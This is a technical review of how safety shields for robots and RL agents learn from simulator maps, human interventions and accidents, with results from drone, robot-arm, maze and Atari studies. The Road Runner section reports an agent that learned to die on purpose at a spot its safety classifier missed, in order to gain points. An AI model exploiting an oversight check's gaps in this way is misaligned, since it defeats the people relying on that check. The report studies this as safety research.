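These labels have the same weakness as the danger map. A drone may be able to turn away from a wall less than a metre ahead, while a direction that is clear for a metre may lead into a narrow dead end. Sadeghi and Levine therefore trained the network further on simulated flights. From each starting point, the simulated drone tried all 1,681 directions, taking a few more steps under its current policy after each, and the simulator scored how close it came to an obstacle. A real drone would have to return to exactly the same spot 1,681 times to collect such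 labels for one image.

Sadeghi and Levine trained a network in simulated hallways that did not look very realistic. They varied the textures, lighting and furniture at random so that the network could not rely on any particular appearance. The network then flew a real drone through real hallways without having trained on any real images. It still had some collisions, but it did better than the methods they compared it with.

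The same idea can train a whole driving policy. In *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), one agent learned to drive in a simulator with access to the true positions of all the traffic, then taught a second agent that had only camera images. The second agent was the first system to complete every task in the original version of CARLA, a standard driving test.

### Situations that look the same

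Privileged labels can be correct even when no classifier could reproduce them from its input. Suppose two situations s and s′ give the same input o, and action a is safe in s but unsafe in s′. The classifier's score is f(o, a) in both situations, so the shield makes the same decision in both and is wrong in one. A larger network or more training wouldn't help, because o contains nothing that distinguishes s from s′.

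Suppose a robot arm holds an opaque bottle that may be full of rice or empty, and tilting it is unsafe only if it is full. If the images look the same in both cases, the shield will allow tilting equally often. If designers accept a miss rate of 12 per cent, so that the shield allows tilting for 12 per cent of full bottles, it will also block tilting for 88 per cent of empty ones. When safe and unsafe situations look the same, the false refusal rate is one minus the miss rate.

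The classifier's score can at least reflect uncertainty. If half the bottles in the training data are full, the classifier can give every bottle a score of 0.5.

Earlier observations sometimes help. It takes two photographs to show how fast a ball is rolling, and the shields of Carr and colleagues used the agent's past observations to rule out places where it could not be. But past observations help only if they contain evidence of a difference that the current image does not show.

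Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a case where it never does. A system has two quantities, x₁ and x₂, and is safe as long as

h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂

is not negative, where ℓ is a positive constant. The classifier receives only x₁, which stays at 0. If x₂ starts at 0, it stays there, and the system is safe forever. If x₂ starts slightly above 0, it grows exponentially. With ℓ = 1, a starting value of 0.01 and growth by a factor of e every second, the system becomes unsafe after about 4.6 seconds. The classifier's input is the same in both cases at every moment, so no function of the whole history can separate them.

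A common safeguard is to check whether a model of the system still predicts the next input correctly. Here it always does because x₁ never changes, so the check passes even as h falls without limit.

The paper's impossibility result holds only if a quantity is hidden, grows over time and can reduce safety without limit. If x₂ affected x₁, the classifier could infer it from how x₁ changes. If x₂ shrank over time or could do only limited damage, the designers could allow for the worst case with a safety margin.

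### Melting wax and pouring rice

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested a real robot arm on two hazards that a colour camera shows badly or too late. The arm's shields used a world model, a network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and predicts how this list will change after an action. Researchers usually call this list a latent, but this report calls it an encoding.

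In one task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. The privileged labels came from an infrared camera, so they needed no simulator. A shield that used both the infrared and colour cameras lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. A shield that used only the colour camera failed to do so in 85 per cent of them.

Correct labels were therefore not enough for the colour-only model. It sometimes recognised danger, but it also predicted that lifting the pan would overheat the wax, so the shield often left the pan where it was.

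Kim and colleagues then trained a third model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its shield lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but usually earlier than necessary and at much more variable temperatures than the shield with an infrared camera. The extra training had taught the model how lifting affects the temperature, but the colour images still did not show what the temperature was.

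Designers can estimate in advance how much an image reveals about the label. Kim and colleagues use

I(Y; X) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y | X) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The result is 0 if the image reveals nothing and 1 if it settles the label. For the wax, it was 0.22 with colour images and 0.80 with infrared ones. Training the model to reconstruct infrared images did not raise the colour figure, which was then 0.15.

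Accuracy gave a more flattering picture. A simple classifier using colour images labelled 87 per cent of the wax examples correctly, but when safe and unsafe examples counted equally, its score was only 63 per cent. (The estimate of I is a lower bound, so a low figure could also mean that the classifier used to calculate it was too simple.)

The other task was pouring rice. A colour image shows a spill once it has happened, but not whether an opaque bottle is full. Before calibration, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused spills. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

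Kim and colleagues used those 50 spills to set each shield's threshold by conformal calibration, with a permitted miss rate of 12 per cent. They then ran 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

| Sensors | Full bottle: pouring allowed | Empty bottle: pouring allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

The colour-only shield treated full and empty bottles nearly alike, as expected from the argument about identical inputs. Calibration kept its miss rate near the target, but the shield then refused 82 per cent of harmless pours. Adding the touch sensor more than tripled the number of harmless pours it allowed at the same miss rate.

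### Limiting the labels to what the camera shows

Designers who can't add a sensor can instead remove the hidden information from the labels. *RAIL* (2026) does this for whole policies by training the teacher agent to use only information its student will also have. Otherwise the student may be unable to copy the teacher's decisions, however long it trains.

*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a shield for a wheeled robot moving around a person. In a simulator, a teacher shield used exact positions to make the smallest correction that kept the robot clear of obstacles. A network learned to make the same corrections from three recent images, the robot's speed and the proposed action. The teacher took the person into account only if at least one of the three images could have shown them.

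This restriction matters more for a network that outputs corrections than for a classifier. If several situations look the same but the teacher brakes for a hidden person in only half of them, a network trained to minimise squared error will learn to brake half as hard in all of them, which may be wrong every time. A classifier would output a risk of 0.5, which is still useful.

The restriction also makes the teacher miss some hazards. The labels count a person behind a corner who has not been in view as absent, so the teacher will allow the robot to drive on. In the rice task, hidden information led to false refusals instead, because of the calibration.

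Yoo and colleagues added a margin for people who change speed or direction after leaving the camera's view. The network collided with the person in 10.8 per cent of simulated runs with the margin and 15.3 per cent without it.

In simulation, an average of 53 per cent of runs were collision-free without a shield, 91.5 per cent with the teacher and 86.1 per cent with the network. On a real robot, 39 of 90 runs were collision-free without the network and 71 of 90 with it. The network had never trained on real images, but the simulator was a photorealistic copy of each test location, and each location had its own network. The results show that what a network learns from privileged labels can carry over from simulated to real images of a known place, but not that the network would work in a new building.

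### When the image shows the hazard but the encoding drops it

A classifier that works from an encoding can miss a hazard that is plainly visible in the image. A world model learns to predict its own next encoding, and it may do this well without recording where the obstacles are. Mootz and colleagues measured this problem in the maze they also used to study conformal calibration.

A ball had to reach a goal in a U-shaped maze with seven free cells, one of which contained a block. Each of the 3,000 episodes had a random block position and 60 random actions. Each action was five pushes on the ball, and it was unsafe if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. About 17 per cent of the actions were unsafe. The network received two images of 64 by 64 pixels and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images showed the block.

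The safety labels can enter the training in three places:

- **Classifier only.** The world model trains without safety labels, and a classifier then learns from its finished encoding.
- **Joint training.** The world model also has to predict the safety labels, so they help to shape the encoding that the planner and the shield share.
- **Separate encoder.** The world model trains without safety labels and serves only the planner. A second, smaller network learns its own encoding from the safety labels, and the shield uses that.

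### Measuring overlap

To compare the encodings, Mootz and colleagues estimated how often a safe action looks the same as an unsafe one. Encodings consist of continuous numbers, so exact matches almost never occur. The researchers therefore sorted similar encodings into 100 groups and similar actions into nine, and called each pairing of an encoding group with an action group a cell. The overlap is the share of safe examples whose cell also contains an unsafe example.

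The overlap sets a minimum on false refusals for any shield that makes one decision per cell. Suppose cell j contains aⱼ safe examples and bⱼ unsafe ones. A shield with no misses must refuse every cell where bⱼ is at least 1, along with all the safe examples in it. The share of safe examples it refuses is therefore at least

D₀ = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)

which is the overlap. A shield that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum, so no higher minimum holds.

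For example, the two five-by-five grids, one with the gap in row 2 and the other with it in row 1, together have 140 safe state-action pairs. If the encoding contains only the agent's coordinates, four of these share a cell with an unsafe pair, an overlap of about 3 per cent. But those four are the moves into the gap from either side, and a shield that blocks them prevents the agent from reaching the goal in either layout. An agent may therefore be unable to do its task even when the overlap is low.

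The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. With 200 cells instead of 100, it fell from 96–97 per cent to 84–86 per cent for the encoding trained without safety labels. If every example had its own cell, the overlap would be 0. The number therefore means little by itself, but it is useful for comparing encodings at the same cell size.

### Results in the maze

Mootz and colleagues trained the same kind of small classifier on each encoding and calibrated it to miss at most 2 per cent of unsafe actions. They then ran a planner with each classifier as its shield.

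| Measure | Classifier only | Joint training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Unsafe actions missed | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Misses where only the block made the action unsafe | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other two designs, with nearly the same miss rate. Without any shield, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the goals, but the ball touched a wall or the block at the end of 48 per cent of all episodes, compared with 7 per cent with the separate encoder.

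The overall miss rate hid a serious weakness in the other two designs, which missed more than a tenth of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. They stayed within the 2 per cent limit because they caught nearly all the unsafe actions near walls. Walls never move, so the ball's position is enough to predict those hazards.

Mootz and colleagues also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The classifier-only shield treated both scenes alike in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and allowing it in 116. Joint training distinguished 10 per cent of the pairs, and the separate encoder 86 per cent. The block was visible in the images, so the classifier-only shield failed because the world model's encoding had dropped it.

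It is less clear why adding the safety labels to the world model's training helped so little. Mootz and colleagues added the label loss and the inverse dynamics loss to the model's own prediction loss, and trained this version only once, with a weight of one on the label loss. A larger weight might have preserved more information about the block.

The classifier also needs the information in a form it can use. When the same small classifier received the exact positions of the ball and the block, it refused 26 per cent of safe actions, compared with 16 per cent when it used the separate encoder. The encoder had probably learned to represent the information in a way that made classification easier, so part of its advantage may come from this rather than from retaining information about the block.

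In the planner test, the ball hit a wall in 6 per cent of episodes with the separate encoder, compared with 1 per cent or fewer with the other two designs. However, the other two designs stopped the ball altogether in more than 60 per cent of episodes with a reachable goal, which also prevented it from hitting walls. The comparison was also slightly uneven because the separate encoder's shield used the classifier that had been trained with that encoder.

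All these results come from one maze and one world model. They include no new positions for the block, and the calibration used random actions instead of a planner's.

Another flaw was that the training labels did not count contacts during the five pushes, so an action in which the ball hit a wall and then braked safely could count as safe. Mootz and colleagues evaluated all three designs with the corrected labels. The comparison is still fair because all three trained on the same mistakes, but each might have refused fewer safe actions if trained on correct labels.

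### Dropped objects and jammed arms

*SafeLoop* applies privileged labels to more complicated hazards, including collisions, a jammed or flailing robot arm, and dropped or knocked-over objects. It protects robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In simulation, its rule-based detectors can treat an arm as stuck if the gripper makes no progress, for example.

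The risk predictor uses recent camera images and other inputs to estimate how likely each type of hazard is in the near future and how soon it would happen. If the risk is high, the arm returns to a saved posture and the model tries again. Because these models' movements are partly random, the next attempt may avoid the hazard.

The tests covered 24 simulated tasks, with 16 runs of each. The table gives the results for one of the three models, π₀.

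| Version | Tasks completed | Runs with a collision, jam or flailing | Runs with a dropped or disturbed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| SafeLoop without images | 42.7% | 14.6% | 21.9% |
| SafeLoop with only the latest moment | 43.7% | 16.1% | 19.8% |

SafeLoop reduced both types of hazard by a factor of about four without reducing the number of completed tasks. The predictor needed both the images and the history. With only the latest moment as input, it did about as badly as with no images, presumably because a still picture doesn't show whether the arm is moving towards an obstacle.

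These figures measure the whole system, so they don't give the predictor's own rates of misses and false refusals. They also depend on what the arm does after a refusal. When the arm stayed where it was and the model chose a new movement, collisions, jams or flailing occurred in 16.6 per cent of runs instead of 5.2 per cent, since an arm already wedged may not get free that way.

Some of the 24 tasks came from a collection that was not used to train the predictor, and they involved new layouts and new kinds of contact. This test is therefore harder than the maze, where all the block's positions were familiar. However, the averages combine these tasks with more familiar ones.

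On real robots, hazards fell by about 78 per cent over three tasks, with 25 runs of each. But the predictor first needed further training on labelled real-world images. The part of the system that decides when to go back needed no further training, because it receives only risk estimates and the arm's recent positions, which mean the same in a simulator as on a real robot.

*SafeLoop* also states that the amount of data needed grows mainly with the variety of hazards, and that each new type requires its own representative labels. A predictor trained on collisions and dropped objects has no examples from which to learn what an overheating pan looks like. In a simulator, the designers could label overheating by adding a temperature rule and running the tasks again. In a real kitchen, they would need an extra sensor during training, as in the wax experiment, or people to label the images.

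## What do labels from people and from accidents cost, and what do they add?

People and accidents can provide labels for hazards that the designers never listed. In a kitchen that nobody has mapped, a person can still recognise an overheating pan, and a burnt pan is evidence of danger even if nobody was watching. But people and accidents provide far fewer labels than a map does, and those labels cover only the situations that an agent happens to meet.

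### Watching an agent play video games

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tested human labels on three Atari video games. One researcher watched a slowed-down game frame by frame and blocked any action that would have caused a catastrophe. The game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. A program recorded every state, the action the agent proposed, and whether the person blocked it. After about 4.5 hours, a neural network trained on these records replaced the person, and the agent kept learning at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

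Losing a video game harms nobody, so the researchers had to decide what would count as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level, usually by touching the coyote that chases the player.

A player can avoid each of these catastrophes at the last moment, so the person watching needed no skill at the game. The researchers left out catastrophes such as losing a point in Pong, where the mistake that causes the loss can come hundreds of frames earlier. The experiment therefore did not test whether people can label the actions that lead to unrecoverable states.

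Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the classifier oversaw them, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one death in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

Other agents received the penalties, but nobody blocked them after the first 4.5 hours. They had far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, though their catastrophe rate did not seem to be falling to zero in any game.

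The Pong classifier also protected agents it had not trained with. One had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the classifier still blocked every attempt. This is encouraging, but the forbidden zone in Pong is always in the same place and therefore easy to recognise.

### Why safer agents make labels more expensive

Saunders and colleagues calculate the time a person has to spend watching as

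C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time the person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe the agent attempts, and N is the number of labelled catastrophes the classifier needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The person spent only about a minute and a half of this on the 120 catastrophes and the rest on safe observations.

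The number of observations per catastrophe was low because the agent was a beginner and often tried to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days of watching around the clock, or 333 eight-hour working days.

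Dangers that are hard to reach cause the same problem. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can die by walking off a ledge, and the paper estimates that agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with ledges. A person would need at least a year to watch all those frames.

Even frequent catastrophes may all be of one kind. The Space Invaders agent starts on the left of the screen. When the person blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it learned to stay to the left of that barrier and seldom went near the other two. The researchers estimated that it would take 70 hours to collect examples from all three barriers, so they started some episodes in the middle or on the right.

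A program with a map can pick 120 unsafe state-action pairs and 120 safe ones without any waiting. A person could label all 240 in just over three minutes, at 0.8 seconds each. Most of the time human labeling takes is therefore spent waiting for dangerous situations, and designers can shorten the wait if they have a simulator that can start the agent anywhere.

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) used a four-by-four grid with fire in some cells. A person blocked unsafe actions for up to 1,000 steps, after which a classifier took over. The grid has at most 64 state-action pairs, and a program with a map could label them all instantly.

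| Agent | Catastrophes on the four-by-four grid without / with the classifier | Catastrophes on the island without / with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Learns by trial and error | 162 / 54 | 188 / 157 |
| First plans with a learned model, then learns by trial and error | 49 / 7 | 100 / 22 |

The island, which is surrounded by water, comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In a separate test on the island, the planning agent's classifier caught every unsafe action after training on 1,000 steps, but 22 catastrophes still occurred during training. The test examples probably did not represent everything the agent did later.

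### How an agent found the classifier's mistakes

Deaths remained in Road Runner because the agent can increase its score by finding a way to die that the classifier doesn't block. If it dies at exactly the right moment on the first level, it repeats part of that level, where it can earn more points than on the harder second level.

An early version of the classifier kept the death rate low for most of training. After 16 million frames, the rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Videos showed the agent moving along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the classifier missed this because the position looked unlike its training examples.

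An agent that explores at random will eventually try some of the actions its classifier misses. If one of them earns a reward, the agent learns to repeat it, and that action can become its main strategy even if missing it would hardly affect the classifier's test score.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the classifier. After retraining, the death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They found some of the errors by looking at frames where the classifier disagreed with the person's label, which is much quicker than checking every frame.

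### Why the Pong agent kept trying

The Pong agent had a different problem. It kept attempting forbidden moves about once every hundred episodes, long after it had mastered the game. The classifier blocked all these attempts, but the researchers wanted to know why a penalty far larger than any possible score had not stopped them.

One possible cause was that the agent chose its actions partly at random. Another was catastrophic forgetting, in which continued learning overwrites what the agent learned earlier. The researchers switched off the randomness, the learning, or both, and counted attempted catastrophes per episode.

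| | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Some randomness in the choice of action | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the action the agent rates highest | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness alone made the attempts more frequent. Switching off the learning reduced them in both cases, so forgetting was probably the main cause. The probability that the agent assigned to a forbidden move kept changing, ranging from one in a billion to 0.3. When it was high, the agent tried the move, received the penalty and again learned to avoid the move.

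Labels from a map would not have prevented this, because the forgetting happened in the agent, not the classifier. They also would not have stopped the Road Runner agent from searching for misses, since any imperfect classifier has some. But they would have avoided a tired person's mistakes and could have covered the top edge of the screen from the beginning. An agent would then have found fewer misses to exploit.

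However, someone would first have had to write the rules for such a map. Saunders and colleagues argue that hand-written programs for recognising danger do not scale to complex environments with many kinds of accident. In Road Runner, such a program would need to predict how the coyote moves, whereas a person could see that the coyote was about to catch the player.

### Stopping a flight that looks unsafe

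*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires less work from the person. The person watches a robot's runs, usually in simulation, and stops a run as soon as it looks unsafe. Each stopped run provides one unsafe state, and the other runs provide safe ones. The person doesn't have to judge individual actions or suggest better ones.

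The classifier compares a new state x with the recorded states. Its score is

s(x) = (squared distance to the nearest unsafe state) − (squared distance to the nearest safe state)

and it raises an alarm if the score is at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, a program calculates this score for each of the N recorded unsafe states, leaving that state itself out of the comparison. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the permitted miss rate. With 25 unsafe states and a permitted miss rate of 20 per cent, this is the 21st score. The method is a form of conformal calibration, but the same unsafe examples serve for both the classifier and the threshold. The designers don't have to set any aside, which is useful when they have so few.

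The guarantee is that, on average, the system fails to raise an alarm in at most a fraction ε of the runs that the person would have stopped. If a fraction β of all runs becomes unsafe, at most εβ of all runs become unsafe without an alarm. Because the guarantee covers whole runs, misses don't add up over the many proposals in an episode. However, it holds only while the robot's policy and surroundings stay the same, and the alarm might come too late to prevent an accident.

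In one simulation, a drone that did not know the positions of several pillars crashed in 52 per cent of its flights. A warning system trained on 25 crashes, with a permitted miss rate of 20 per cent, raised the alarm in time to prevent every collision in 50 test flights. In another test, a drone used a camera to fly towards a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped the 45 in which the drone seemed unlikely to get through. A system trained on 30 of these stopped flights and 100 safe ones had an average miss rate within the permitted level.

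In a third test, the labels came from a researcher who stopped 52 of 100 simulated flights. In some, the drone had flown too low over a table or too near a gate, although it had not hit anything. A map of obstacles does not show what distance the people in the room consider too close. Feldman and colleagues then changed the drone's policy to take these labels into account, and in 30 flights a real drone avoided some of the behaviour the researcher had objected to.

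Such judgements can vary between people. Feldman and colleagues suggest training a separate classifier on each person's labels and testing how well it recognises the states where the other person stopped the agent. If the classifiers disagree, the system can raise an alarm whenever either one does, which satisfies both people but causes more false alarms.

### Dangers missing from the examples

The guarantee does not cover kinds of failure that are missing from the labels. Feldman and colleagues tested this by collecting crashes only from flights that began in one half of a room. The miss rate rose well above the permitted 5 per cent when more of the test flights began in the other half and the drone hit different pillars. When a quarter of the training flights began in the other half, the miss rate stayed close to 5 per cent.

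Changing the robot's behaviour can have a similar effect. When the drone's planner treated the suspected unsafe states as obstacles, collisions fell only from 52 to 32 per cent. The drone avoided the places where it had crashed before but crashed at the corners of the pillars, which the labels did not cover. Unlike the agent in Road Runner, it gained nothing from crashing. Collisions fell to 14 per cent when the drone kept its original planner but switched to following an earlier safe flight if the planned route led into a suspected unsafe state.

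As in other forms of conformal calibration, the permitted miss rate cannot be below 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of unsafe examples. For 25 examples, this minimum is 3.8 per cent. The 120 labelled catastrophes from Pong could not support a miss rate below 1/121, or about 0.8 per cent, even if they were independent, which examples from a single game probably aren't.

A person would have to watch for about 370 hours to collect the 9,999 examples needed for a miss rate of 0.01 per cent if the agent attempted catastrophes as often as the beginner in Pong did. At the more careful agent's rate, it would take 25 years.

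### One label for a whole run

People can also watch a complete run and accept or reject it. This takes little effort per run, but a rejection doesn't show which step was dangerous, so the classifier has to learn this by comparing many runs.

*Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) started with 20 labelled runs and asked a human expert to label 50 more in each round. Its three case studies took an average of 9, 17 and 6 rounds, or about 470, 870 and 320 labelled runs. Harder tasks can need many more. For simulated robot tasks, *TraCeS* (2025) reports about 2,600 to 9,000 labelled runs per task for the methods that learned from such labels. A program can label this many runs if it already has a rule for what is unsafe, but few people would want to label them by hand.

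Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) report a better result in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*. Using only feedback on whole runs, their agents performed nearly as well in several domains as agents that knew the exact safety costs. Sparse labels can therefore be enough for some tasks. The feedback can come from a person or a program, so the result doesn't necessarily show that a person could supply these labels.

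### Which action caused the accident?

Labels from accidents need no observer, but they do need a way to decide which earlier action caused the accident. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) labels the last few states before an accident as dangerous and all earlier states in that run as safe. The designers choose how many states count as dangerous, a number the paper calls the fear radius. A classifier learns from equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and its output serves as a penalty for the agent.

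The track from the earlier sections, where the hazard begins at position 10, shows why this number is hard to choose. Suppose an agent at (6,3), meaning position 6 and speed 3, keeps its speed, reaches (9,3) and crashes. It could still have stopped from (6,3), so only the last state should count as dangerous. In another run, the agent accelerates from (4,2) to (7,3), brakes, reaches (9,2) and crashes. It was already certain to crash at (7,3), so the last two states should count. The correct fear radius is therefore 1 for the first run and 2 for the second.

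The rule's label also doesn't depend on the action, so at (6,3) braking, which is safe, gets the same label as the two fatal actions.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* does use state-action pairs. Because surviving an action does not prove it safe, the classifier uses no "safe" labels and instead compares pairs from runs that ended in an accident with pairs from all runs. If F is its output for a pair, the risk is

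F / (1 − F)

Suppose 10 per cent of runs end in an accident, and one pair makes up 3 per cent of the pairs in those runs but only 0.5 per cent of the pairs in all runs. The ideal output is F = 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.005) = 0.375, which gives a risk of 0.6. The output never needs to be above 0.5, because an output of 0.5 already means a risk of 1.

During training, the method ends an episode when the risk of the next action is above 0.9, and it reduces the agent's reward in proportion to the risk. The paper tested it on four simulated robots that had to move without falling over. It did much better than two methods that did not use a model of the robot's movements. It did about as well as a third method that used such a model, slightly worse on two of the robots and better on the other two. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

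However, the paper's algorithm stores only the last pair before each accident as a dangerous example. On the track, it would store braking at (9,2), which was the best the agent could do there, instead of the acceleration from (4,2) that made the accident unavoidable. The agent must also have accidents before the classifier can learn anything, which the paper accepts as inevitable in an unknown environment.

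### Never making the same mistake twice

Designers can also forbid any action that has already caused an accident. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) keeps a table of catastrophic state-action pairs, and the shield blocks every pair in it. If the entries are correct, the table never causes a false refusal. Several agents can share the table, so each learns from the others' accidents. In tests on a purpose-built lava grid, agents with the table made fewer catastrophic mistakes and earned more reward than agents trained with several established methods.

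The agent still has to make each mistake once. The five-by-five grid with a gap in the lava has ten unsafe pairs, so the agent could fall into the lava up to ten times before the table was complete. The table would also fail if the gap moved to another row, as a classifier that memorises coordinates does. If the table also stored the layout, it would have no entries for the new layout.

The approach requires distinct states, because a robot whose position can take any value almost never returns to exactly the same state. The number of common mistakes also has to be small enough to store. If memory is short, a Bloom filter can store them in less space. It never loses an entry, but it occasionally blocks a pair that was not stored. For robots with continuous positions, the paper suggests combining the table with a classifier that generalises to similar situations. The classifier may make mistakes,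 but the table keeps the agent from repeating those it has already made.

The method also assumes that someone tells the agent which action was to blame. With a simulator, a program can work backwards from the accident to the action that made it unavoidable. On the track, it would find that no action at (9,2) or (7,3) prevents the crash, but that the agent could have avoided it by braking at (4,2). A map makes the same calculation possible for every state. Without a simulator, experts would have to investigate each accident, as they do after plane crashes, which is realistic only if accidents are rare.

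### Learning how far away the danger is

Knowing the true distance to the water helped Mani and colleagues' agent explore the island. Most environments don't provide this distance, so the researchers then estimated it from experience. After each run, a program labels every state with the number of steps the agent took from there before something unsafe happened. If nothing unsafe happened, every state in that run gets the highest value. A network learns to predict these labels as a probability distribution, and the agent receives the predictions as an additional input.

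These labels give the number of steps the agent took before reaching a hazard, while the danger map gives the fewest steps needed to reach one. If an agent starts three steps from the lava and wanders for 20 steps before falling in, its starting state gets a label of 20.

The additional input helped agents in several simulated tasks, but it did not make learning safe. In one task, a robot hand had to turn a pen without dropping it. One standard method dropped the pen an average of 6,667 times during training without the input and 4,797 times with it. In a driving task, the same method completed 9 per cent of the drives without the input and 47 per cent with it. Its collisions fell from about 2,700 to 2,000, which would still be unacceptable on real roads.

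Mani and colleagues also describe a situation that their method gets wrong. An agent that enters a long one-way track ending in a hazard can no longer avoid the hazard, but the network gives it a low risk because the hazard is many steps away. The procedure for finding unrecoverable states would label the first step onto the track as unsafe.

### The three sources side by side

| | Map | People | Accidents |
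|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every state-action pair, if the environment is small enough | What the agent does while someone watches | What the agent has already done |
| Typical errors | One missing hazard or wrong rule gives many wrong labels | Lapses of attention and differences of opinion | Blaming the wrong action, or counting a lucky one as safe |
| Delay | None, since the labels exist before training | The person has to react before the action takes effect, or watch a recording later | The label comes after the harm, and often long after the mistake |
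| Cost | Writing down the hazards and the rules of movement | 0.8 seconds per observation in Pong, mostly for safe ones | At least one accident, and thousands in some simulations |
| Hazards nobody listed | Labelled as safe | Labelled correctly if the person recognises them | Discovered at the first accident |

A map is the best source of labels in most rows where it is available, but it is the worst in the last row, because a classifier trained on it learns to accept a hazard that nobody listed. People are the only source that can identify such a hazard before it does harm.

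### Why success with complete labels says little about sparse ones

A classifier network that works well when trained on labels from a map may not work as well with labels from people or accidents. Those labels differ from the map's in number, in the situations they cover, and in what "safe" means.

In the five-by-five grid with the gap, a map labels all ten unsafe pairs. An agent that follows the shortest route takes four actions, none of them unsafe. If it also picks a random action 5 per cent of the time, it steps from the gap into the lava about once in 40 crossings. Almost all its accidents happen there, so they label only two unsafe pairs. A classifier trained on these labels has hardly any evidence about the other eight, which the agent will reach if it ever has to take another route.

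A person watching the same agent would have the same problem, because people can block only actions the agent proposes. A beginner agent provides more varied examples but needs more interventions or has more accidents.

Designers also can't choose how many unsafe examples they get from people and accidents, although they can with a map. An unsafe action that nobody notices may end up among the safe examples. In Road Runner, correcting such errors for 20 minutes made more difference than hours of additional training might have.

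The number of labeled examples a classifier needs depends on the hazard. A hundred or so were enough in Pong, where the whole rule was to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen. The same method failed to prevent all deaths in Road Runner, where the agent could die in many different ways and had an incentive to find new ones. A good result with labels from a map shows that the network can represent the rule, but not how many examples the network needs to learn it.

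Designers who have a map of the hazards can measure how much sparse or wrong labels harm a classifier by degrading the map's labels on purpose. They could keep only the labels for actions that an agent took, or only those from the last step before an accident, and turn a few per cent of the unsafe labels into safe ones to imitate an inattentive person. They can then train a classifier on the remaining labels and test it against the complete set. This requires no accidents and no time from human labellers. It would also show which kind of sparse label harms the classifier most in their environment.

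### Starting with the map and adding other labels

Designers can train the classifier on a map first and add labels from people or accidents later. This way, the classifier recognises the common hazards before the agent takes its first real step, and people can concentrate on the hazards the map left out.

The evidence for this order is indirect, because it comes from a network that first learned from experience rather than from a map. Mani and colleagues trained the network in a simulated task with buttons, hazards and moving objects, then moved it to a related task with different hazards. Without further training, the network helped an agent learn faster than an agent without one, though a network trained from scratch on the new task did better in the end. When the original network kept training on the new task, it did as well as the one trained from scratch and brought the agent within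 the safety limit sooner. This suggests that early knowledge of hazards is useful as long as later training can revise it.

However, starting with the map makes the later human labels slower to collect. An agent that already avoids the known hazards gets into danger less often, so a person must watch longer to see an unsafe action. If the agent meets an unlisted hazard once in 100,000 observations, collecting 120 examples takes 110 days, the same as with the careful Pong agent.

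Saunders and colleagues suggest calling the person only when the agent is somewhere unfamiliar, or blocking the action and asking the person about it later. This could save a lot of time, but the program that triggers these requests must detect every new danger. It has a reasonable chance of detecting a kind of object that never appeared in training. It is much less likely to detect a hazard that was in the training environment but not on the map, because the classifier was trained on many examples of that hazard labeled "safe".

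Accident labels can reveal the classifier's misses but not its false refusals, because the agent never makes a blocked move. Only a person or a corrected map can show that a blocked move would have been harmless.

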